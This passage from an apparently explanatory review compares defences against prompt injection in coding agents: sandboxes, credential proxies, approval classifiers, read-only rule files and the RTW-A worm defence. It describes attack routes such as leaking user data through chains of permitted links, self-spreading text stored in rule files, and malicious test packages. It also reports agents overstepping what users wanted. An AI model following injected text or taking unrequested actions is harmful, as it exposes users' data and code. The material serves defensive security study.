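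One of Meta's hypothetical examples is a coding agent that works on a company's internal systems with few interruptions. For that reason, the company filters everything the agent reads by author. This suits a company whose employees write most of the material, but an open-source project using the same filter would lose bug reports it needs from outsiders.

Meta gives design examples for its rule but no measured results. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. For example, a coding agent in a container with no private data can still add a harmful line of code to a project. Meta's answer, in effect, is that the rule aims to prevent only the most severe consequences. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to giving agents as few privileges as possible, and warns that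 a user might still approve a dangerous action without thinking.

### Limiting what a command can reach

Sandboxes apply even after an injection has succeeded against the model. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the operating system enforces the limits on Claude Code's shell commands and on any programs they start. A program outside the sandbox relays network traffic, allowing connections to approved sites and asking the user about new ones.

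In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. This measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts might improve safety indirectly if people check the remaining ones more carefully. The sandbox that stopped AgentWorm is more direct evidence, but it worked by discarding all file changes, which a coding agent normally has to keep.

Coding often requires network access, for example to install a package or read documentation. OpenAI tries to reduce the agent's need for live access in two ways. In the cloud version of Codex, set-up scripts can download what the project needs before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline by default. These scripts run with full internet access, so they need a separate review. For web searches, Codex normally uses stored copies of pages instead of live ones. This makes it harder for an attacker to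 plant malicious content at short notice, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

Permitted connections are the main weakness of network limits. Willison describes a case from Claude's chat app, which could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site where each of Claude's requests complied with these rules, but together the links it followed revealed the user's name, city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on pages it had opened.

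InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures along permitted network paths and at the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of its products. It still puts most of its engineering effort into containment, because any probabilistic defence will miss some attacks. Retraining a model against one attack doesn't rule out the next, whereas developers can close a leaking path once they find it.

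Keeping credentials out of the sandbox limits the damage from a leak. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent uses a substitute GitHub credential. A program outside the sandbox checks each GitHub request, for example to confirm that the agent is saving to the permitted branch, before replacing the substitute with the real credential. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it. A hijacked agent can still save harmful code to the permitted branch, so someone has to review that branch before merging it.

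There is much less evidence for package checks. A company can restrict agents to a private registry of reviewed packages or check a package's age and history before installation, but there appears to be no published trial of how often such checks stop an injected coding agent.

Willison gives an example that would be difficult for any approval system. A project's package includes instructions for running its tests, and one step fetches a second package that steals data. Downloading test files is normal, so neither the user nor a classifier has an obvious reason to refuse. Allowing only reviewed packages would block the second one if nobody had approved it, but it would also cause a delay whenever a project needs a new package.

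### Approval by people and by classifiers

Approval prompts work only if people read them, and many users skip some or all of them. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every shell command in advance. Another 43% had allowed general-purpose programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

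In the experiment with hired testers, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. When people approve prompts as casually as these testers did, adding a human check to the automatic one provides almost no extra protection.

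Anthropic has also tested the classifier on records of real and artificial actions. The classifier's quick first check flags any doubtful action, and a slower second check re-examines the flagged ones.

| Test set | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
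| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. A false block usually requires only one more attempt. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block, if the blocks were independent.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, which were mistakes by an overeager agent rather than injections. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the classifier suits people who would otherwise turn off permission checks, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of important systems.

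Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the project it was protecting. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen, where the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task.

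A classifier can also make an attack worse. In a few of Rehberger's tests, Claude noticed that it had started malware and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no valuable credentials, and Willison agrees. The automatic reviewer in Codex is designed to work alongside a sandbox. It reviews only actions that need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox. A harmful edit to the project can be made inside the sandbox, so neither control would stop it.

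### Stopping injected text from coming back

For a recursive attack to work, the agent's own output must return to it as an instruction. Rule files are a convenient place for that output because agents treat them as a stable reference throughout their work, as *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) explains. The simplest protection is to stop the agent from changing these files. Even when Codex can write to the rest of a project, it keeps three folders read-only by default, including those that hold its own configuration and the project's Git data.

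Making files read-only for the agent causes little inconvenience, since people can still edit them. But OpenAI protects only certain folders, and many projects keep AGENTS.md, a rule file, outside them. Making a file read-only also doesn't help if it was already malicious when the user downloaded the project.

Messages passed between agents need a different check because they are a normal part of the work. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier examines a task when one agent hands it to another, because the second agent's classifier would otherwise treat the first agent's instruction as the user's. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything that agent did. If something looks wrong, the first agent receives the results with a warning. Anthropic doesn't give a separate success rate for these checks. A warning could fail for the same reason that tagging messages with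 the sender's name did.

### The May 2026 re-entry defence

Zha and Wang began by testing whether ordinary permissions could stop their worm on one of the three agent programs they studied. When they disabled messaging, the agent still saved the malicious text but couldn't spread it. When they disabled file writing, the text could spread but didn't persist. The worm stopped only when they disabled both, which also kept the agent from doing its normal work.

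Their own defence, called RTW-A, looks for a particular sequence of events. Text from an untrusted source goes into a file f, the agent later reads f, and the agent then does something risky:

write(f) → read(f) → risky action

Each event can be harmless by itself. The defence tries to break the sequence at whichever point interferes least with the agent's work, using four rules:

- **Sealed instructions.** The agent can't change the files that define its identity and basic rules. Only a trusted update from outside can.
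- **Labels on files.** The program around the model labels each file that came from outside or that the agent wrote after reading untrusted text. It won't show a labelled file to a model that can still take risky actions.
- **Quarantined memory.** New notes go into a separate store that the agent doesn't load automatically. The program moves a note into trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from a permitted source and has a limited lifetime. General instructions for the future don't fit the format.
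- **Reduced permissions.** After the model reads a web page, an email or another agent's message, it can still summarise or analyse text but loses the power to take risky actions.

Software other than the model can still inspect a labelled file if it returns only limited output, such as an error code. The model can't remove labels, so a misled model can't mark its own notes as safe. This is an advantage over asking the model to be careful.

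RTW-A's quarantine resembles the one proposed in EVOMAL, but it replaces most of the reviewing with fixed checks on the form of a note. Replacing review this way would be harder for skills, because a harmful program can have the same form as a useful one.

Zha and Wang report that RTW-A blocked every attack they had demonstrated on the program they tested, without disrupting legitimate work. This result supports the idea, but they do not give the number of trials, the number of ordinary tasks completed or the added delay, and they did not test an attacker who adapted to the defence.

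They also prove that no worm can complete the sequence under RTW-A. The proof assumes that every relevant read and every risky action goes through the controlling program, that labels survive from one session to the next, that the system starts clean, and that only something outside the model can remove a label. The result then follows almost directly from the rules, which forbid the sequence. The assumptions are hard to meet on a real computer, where programs can often reach files in ways the agent's developer didn't expect.

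The proof also assumes that the program denies every risky action after the model has read untrusted text, but the design lets a user approve the action instead. Because people readily approve such requests, a system with that option would not keep the guarantee.

RTW-A would greatly hinder a coding agent. Its list of risky actions includes running shell commands and writing executable scripts, so once the bug-fixing agent had read the stranger's report, it could not run tests without asking the maintainer each time or handing the work to a fresh session. Code that the agent wrote after reading the report would also carry a label, which would restrict later sessions that needed to read it. The rules for memory and instruction files are easier to adopt on their own, because an agent rarely has to change those files to fix a bug.

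### What each defence stops and leaves open

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions | Many ordinary injections, from any source | Text that imitates a trusted speaker or arrives in a trusted position; adaptive attacks |
| Filters | Text that resembles known attacks | Channels the filter doesn't read; harmful rules that look normal |
| Security skills | Many openly harmful requests | Injection through files (untested); attackers who know the rules |
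| CaMeL | Untrusted text adding actions or sending data where the rules forbid | False data; harmful code inside a permitted edit; side channels |
| Rule of Two | The most severe outcomes, if developers apply it correctly | Harmful changes by an agent with no private data; careless approvals |
| Sandboxes and network limits | Access to files and sites outside the set limits | Leaks through permitted connections; harmful edits to the project |
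| Limited or short-lived credentials | Theft of a lasting credential | Misuse of whatever access the agent still has |
| Package checks | Known malware and unreviewed packages | Reviewed packages that later turn malicious; no published trial with injected agents |
| Human approval | Dangerous commands that the user notices | Most dangerous commands, once approving becomes a habit |
| Automated approval | Most dangerous commands in Anthropic's tests | Actions that look routine; edits inside the project |
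| Read-only instruction files | An agent rewriting its own rules | Files that were malicious from the start; unprotected rule files |
| Quarantine for notes and skills | Unreviewed text or code returning in later sessions | Harm when the agent first runs the code; mistakes by the reviewer |
| RTW-A | Stored text returning to an agent that can take risky actions | Actions a user approves; reads and writes outside the program's control |
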